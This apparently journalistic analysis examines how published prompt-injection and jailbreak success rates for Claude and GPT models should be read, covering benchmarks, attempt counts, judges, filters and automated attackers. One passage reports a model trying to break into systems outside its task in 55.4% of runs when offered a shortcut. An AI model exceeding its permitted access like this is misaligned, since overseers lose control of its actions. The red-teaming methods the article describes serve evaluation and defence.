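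The companies say even less about the judge. In the browser tests, a program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. For the refusal tests, neither company names the judge or gives its error rates alongside the results. Those errors can affect the scores. When GPT-5.2 Instant scored below its predecessor on a safety test, OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the failures to the judge.

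Both companies give reasons for testing without the full set of safeguards. OpenAI wants to measure the model's own resistance, which is only one layer of protection, and says its production classifiers make jailbreaks much harder. It also warns that its test prompts are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary traffic.

In OpenAI's comparison, some of Astra's advantage over earlier GPT models may come from how the prompts were selected, as when testers re-test only the prompts that worked. Attacker models wrote the fixed prompts to defeat the earlier models, and OpenAI says it therefore expected those models to score worse. Astra might also have learned to resist one attacker's style. OpenAI partly addresses this separate problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it didn't use to produce training data.

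### Checking the coin-toss formula against published numbers

When a company publishes success rates for several numbers of attempts, readers can check whether every scenario could have the same success probability. For example, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark on that November 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every scenario had a 4.7% success probability, the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

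The scenarios must therefore have differed widely in difficulty. If attacks never succeeded in 37% of the scenarios and each attempt in the others had a 7.5% chance of success, the rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, which fits all three numbers. A more gradual spread of difficulty, with some nearly impossible scenarios, could fit just as well.

The gap was even bigger for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that followed. VentureBeat reports that attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every scenario had the same chance of success on each attempt, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. That figure probably represents 11 of 14 scenarios, since Anthropic's later tests of this kind used 14. The Wilson interval for the success rate on similar scenarios would then be 52% to 92%.

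The next table repeats the check on newer results from Gray Swan's current benchmark. The July figures come from Anthropic's Opus 5 system card, and the September figures come from the Fable 5.1 card.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts, if all scenarios were alike | 15 attempts, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8 (July) | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (July) | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
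| Fable 5 (September) | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 (September) | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The published rate is lower in every row, as expected if scenarios differ. Only the first gap is large, and rounding makes the smallest ones uncertain. A published 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, so the prediction for Opus 5 in July could be anything from 2.2% to 3.7%.

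For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also reports the counts, which were five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If every run had that same chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 0.7% in ten attempts and 1.05% in 15, almost exactly the published 0.7% and 1.0%. But five successes are too few to show whether the scenarios are equally hard. With about 193 runs for each of the 37 scenarios, the ASR@15 would be 1.05% if the successes came from five different scenarios and 0.9% if they all came from one.

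Anthropic's tests with 200 attempts per scenario are more informative. They use Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains against earlier Claude models and then runs against newer ones on the same scenarios. In July, 0.56% of Shade's attempts against Opus 5 as a coding agent succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, compared with the roughly 27 expected if all the scenarios were equally vulnerable.

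The attacker succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) across the 14 scenarios where Opus 5 operated a graphical interface. All 15 successes came from one scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%, so the average describes neither that scenario nor the other 13. In each of the other 13, all 200 attempts failed, which still leaves an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate.

For Opus 4.5, the published results went up to 100 attempts, but the current Gray Swan figures stop at 15. Anthropic says the new benchmark has more varied and realistic scenarios and gives more signal at low numbers of attempts, and that Claude models had nearly perfect scores on the old one. It also argues that its tests with 200 attempts allow more than real attackers usually get, because repetition makes detection more likely. That argument is reasonable for an attack on a closely watched product, but less convincing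 for an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of people's agents.

Readers can still put limits on the rate for a more persistent attacker. If attempts at each scenario are independent, then for any $m$ larger than $k$,

$$\text{ASR@}k \;\le\; \text{ASR@}m \;\le\; 1-(1-\text{ASR@}k)^{m/k}$$

For Opus 5, a success rate of 4.8% within 15 attempts implies a rate between 4.8% and 28% within 100. For GPT-6 Astra, 8.5% within 15 attempts implies between 8.5% and 45% within 100. The lower limit applies if no further scenarios succeed, and the upper limit if all scenarios are equally hard. These ranges don't account for sampling error, and they apply only to the same scenarios and the same kind of attacks.

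### The same model with different scores

Anthropic and OpenAI have published different attack success rates on the Gray Swan benchmark for GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra. The success rate within 15 attempts is 20.0% in Anthropic's July card and 27.0% in OpenAI's September card. Anthropic used a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, while OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, including some from a later competition.

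Attacks on Opus 5 also succeeded more often when the set of scenarios was larger, with the rate rising from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. If the rate on the original 28 scenarios hadn't changed, the nine new ones must have averaged 13.5%. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5. The two September figures give a ratio of less than six, and even this comparison is rough because the companies tested with different safeguards.

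A different choice of scenarios could easily move the rate this much. If attacks in each of the 28 scenarios either always or never succeeded within 15 attempts, the margin of error on Sol's 20.0%, as an estimate for similar scenarios, would be about ±15 points. The 1,130 attacks don't remove this uncertainty, because many of them target the same scenario.

The choice of attacks can also favour some models. Competitors tailor their attacks to the models in the competition, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark. In July, Anthropic included Gemini 3.1 Pro with a warning that it had been in the competition. Since September, Anthropic has left such models out. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that none of the attacks were designed for the Claude models in the chart.

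Sometimes the responses come from a different model than the one being tested. Filters around Fable 5.1 send some requests to the older Opus 4.8, and Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave these filters on. In the September coding test with Shade, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response, so the published success rate of 9.26% is almost entirely a result for Opus 4.8. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, which gives an upper bound of 0.8% on the success rate for such requests. But the filters determined which requests reached Fable 5.1, so these requests may have been easier to resist.

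The filters probably also explain much of the change in Opus 5's result on the 40 coding scenarios. In July, attacks succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and at least once in 13 scenarios. In September, when Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests, they succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and at least once in 27 scenarios.

Anthropic says that the switch to an older model doesn't weaken Fable 5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark, based on one success in 1,653 runs on the older model and four in 5,471 on Fable 5.1. The Wilson intervals are 0.01% to 0.34% for the older model and 0.03% to 0.19% for Fable 5.1, so either true rate could be several times the other.

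Settings can be wrong without anyone noticing. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" had let Claude 5 models reason before answering, because the default had changed. With the correct setting, attackers' success rate against Opus 5 in the graphical interface test rose from 0.39% to 3.57%, and the number of vulnerable scenarios rose from one to four. The new filters may have contributed to the increase, but the rate with reasoning turned on fell over the same period.

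A better attacker made a much bigger difference than any of this. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the share of successful attempts, with reasoning on and without the extra probes that check for injected instructions.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
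| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker and less safe against the second. Anthropic thinks the second attacker had a far greater advantage than real attackers would, since it trained on the test scenarios, but still plans to make it the main coding benchmark. This is a good decision, because nothing in the old results suggested that a rate of 2.7% could become 91%.

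Two smaller discrepancies show how much published rates can depend on details of the calculation. In the test with 61 malicious coding requests, Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the time in the July card and 83.6% in the September one. Re-runs alone are unlikely to produce a drop that large, and Anthropic attributes such changes to updates to the test. None of July's four refusal rates corresponds to a whole number of refusals out of 610, so Anthropic must have left out some runs or averaged them differently.

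Fable 5 also has two single-attempt rates on the September Gray Swan benchmark. The headline rate is 0.6%. The other is about 1.25%, the overall rate implied by the separate rates for responses from Fable 5 (1.43%) and from the older models (1.13%). The two may differ because the headline rate weights every scenario equally, while the other gives more weight to scenarios with more attacks.

### How 99.79% and 8.5% fit together

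OpenAI reports 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal test of indirect prompt injection, meaning that 0.21% of queries led to a successful attack. An attacker with 15 attempts on that test would succeed at most 3.1% of the time, because differences between scenarios can only lower the rate. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts is 8.5%, so the number of attempts explains only part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%.

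A success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts requires an average of at least 0.59% per attempt, so Gray Swan's attacks were nearly three times as effective as OpenAI's own, or more. Training may be part of the reason. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red attacks in its internal test, whereas people in a public competition will try things that GPT-Red doesn't.

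The two tests also suggest different amounts of progress. On the internal test, resistance rose from 96.23%, apparently for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.79%, so failures became 18 times rarer. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate over 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Some of this difference could arise because the benchmark allows 15 attempts. If an attack that always works becomes 18 times less likely to succeed on each attempt, it still has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in 15.

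OpenAI was more explicit about such limits in its earlier card for GPT-5.2. It took its prompt injection tests from the same data as the training examples and said the results therefore didn't show how the model would handle new attacks.

By coincidence, 8.5% is also Astra's failure rate on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of those requests and Sol refused 59%. This second 8.5% is the share of requests that Astra didn't refuse, and it doesn't involve 15 attempts or hidden instructions.

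### No successes in 1,290 attempts

The July card for Opus 5 included a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded. The Decoder soon ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

All 1,290 attempts failed, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the average success rate per attempt. Estimating the risk on similar websites, rather than these particular ones, requires counting scenarios instead of attempts. Attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of such scenarios where an attacker would succeed within ten attempts. That is a very good result, but the problem is far from solved if millions of people use the agent.

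The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. For the September version, Anthropic found the attacks by testing Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models, so nobody adapted them to Opus 5. In that version, one of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5 succeeded with all safeguards on, after a filter had passed the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successes in this test by hand and says they all came from low-severity scenarios.

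A model that resists every attempt in one setting can still be vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

OpenAI makes a similar point about a test with no outside attacker. It gave Astra very hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut that required breaking into parts of the system outside the task. Sol tried to take the shortcut 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't prove Astra would respect every such limit, because the test covered only two planted services in an unusual situation. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limitations.

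### An independent test of three Claude models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested jailbreaks, rather than prompt injections, on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 using 7,826 harmful requests. An attacker model without safety training wrote the jailbreaks. In the tree search attack, the attacker developed several versions of a prompt over up to three rounds, using the target's responses. In the persuasion attack, it reworded the request once, without feedback.

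A scoring model flagged possible successes, and five judge models from different companies then assessed them. In the main results, a response counts as harmful if at least four judges agreed that it was.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both attacks combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Both, if one judge is enough | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
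| Both, if all five must agree | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the Gray Swan benchmark, but it did worst here by the main measure. The results differ because the benchmark tests whether a model resists hidden instructions, while the test here is whether it refuses a persuasive user.

In this study, Franco counts a whole tree search as one attempt, even though it sends several prompts. The combined rate therefore averages attackers who send several prompts with attackers who send only one. Franco also tried six simple disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, on every request to the two older models. Against Opus 4.8, 80 of 46,956 attempts succeeded, or 0.17%. Since each request was tried six times, these successes could cover as much as 1% of the requests if each was for a different one.

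With so many requests, randomness in individual responses hardly affects the overall rate. The margin of error on Fable 5.1's 7.6% under persuasion is about ±0.6 points, so chance can't explain the gap between that and Fable 5's 0.4%. But Franco ran each attack only once per request, so we can't estimate how many more requests would succeed on a second or tenth try. Related requests also tend to succeed together. Fable 5.1's combined rate was 45.6% for requests about psychological manipulation and far lower in most other subcategories.

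A bigger problem is that Franco changed the attacker model between rounds. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one with 27 billion parameters attacked Fable 5.1 some months later. If the newer attacker writes more persuasive prompts, it would make Fable 5.1 look worse.

Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped both attacks about equally, but that the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under tree search was zero once empty responses were excluded. The study's figures for that comparison are 9.7% and 12.1%, so there was a small gap. A newer attacker could also be better at persuasion in particular. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco says nobody has done this.

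Disagreement among the judges adds further uncertainty. Of the responses that reached the panel, Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% as harmful, while the other four judges confirmed between 58% and 67%. The unanimous rate therefore depends heavily on Gemini. Opus 4.8 looks worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two judges are enough, and better if at least three must agree. Fable 5 ranks best under every rule.

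Franco expects the panel's biases to affect all three models in the same direction because the judges are the same, but Fiedler's biology test showed that a judge can make very different errors on different models. In a manually checked sample of Fable 5.1's responses to persuasion that the five judges had confirmed as jailbreaks, about a fifth began with a refusal or a warning but then gave the harmful content. Franco rightly counts these as jailbreaks, but a careless judge might miss them, and some models may write this way more than others. Nobody has checked the verdicts by hand on a large scale.

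Fable 5 also returned an empty response 44% of the time, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Without the empty responses, the three success rates under tree search are similar, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Under persuasion they remain far apart, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% in the same order. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes mostly from declining to reply.

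That helps explain the result, but an attacker gets nothing from an empty response. The original rates are therefore the ones that measure risk, unless some of the empty responses came from technical errors, in which case an attacker could try again.

Fable 5 was probably the hardest of the three to jailbreak with these attacks. Fable 5.1 is likely weaker against persuasion, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the attacker changed.

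### Questions to ask about a published rate

In July 2026, Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a new classifier to block a jailbreak that had led to US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". If 1% of attempts get through at random, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the same 1% of wordings always get through, repeating a blocked wording never works, but trying 100 different wordings still gives a 63% chance.

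A reader who wants to know what a figure like this means can ask:

- What is a "case"? It could be a response, a conversation, a harmful goal or a scenario with many attempts.
- How many attempts did the attacker get, and could it learn from earlier refusals?
- How many different prompts or scenarios were there, and how many successes? A rate from 14 scenarios is imprecise even after 2,800 attempts.
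- If there is an interval, does it cover only these prompts or also similar ones?
- Which model, settings and safeguards produced the responses? When a researcher reported jailbreaking Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from another model, according to SecurityWeek.
- What counted as harmful, and who decided? Anthropic said that the outputs which did come from Fable 5 contained only general information that was already public. An outside judge with a different standard might have counted them.
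- Where did the attacks come from? A model should do well on attacks that its developer used in training, and a new model will usually beat an old one on prompts chosen because the old one failed.
- Has anyone tried a stronger attacker on the same scenarios?
- If the rate is zero, how high could the true rate be?
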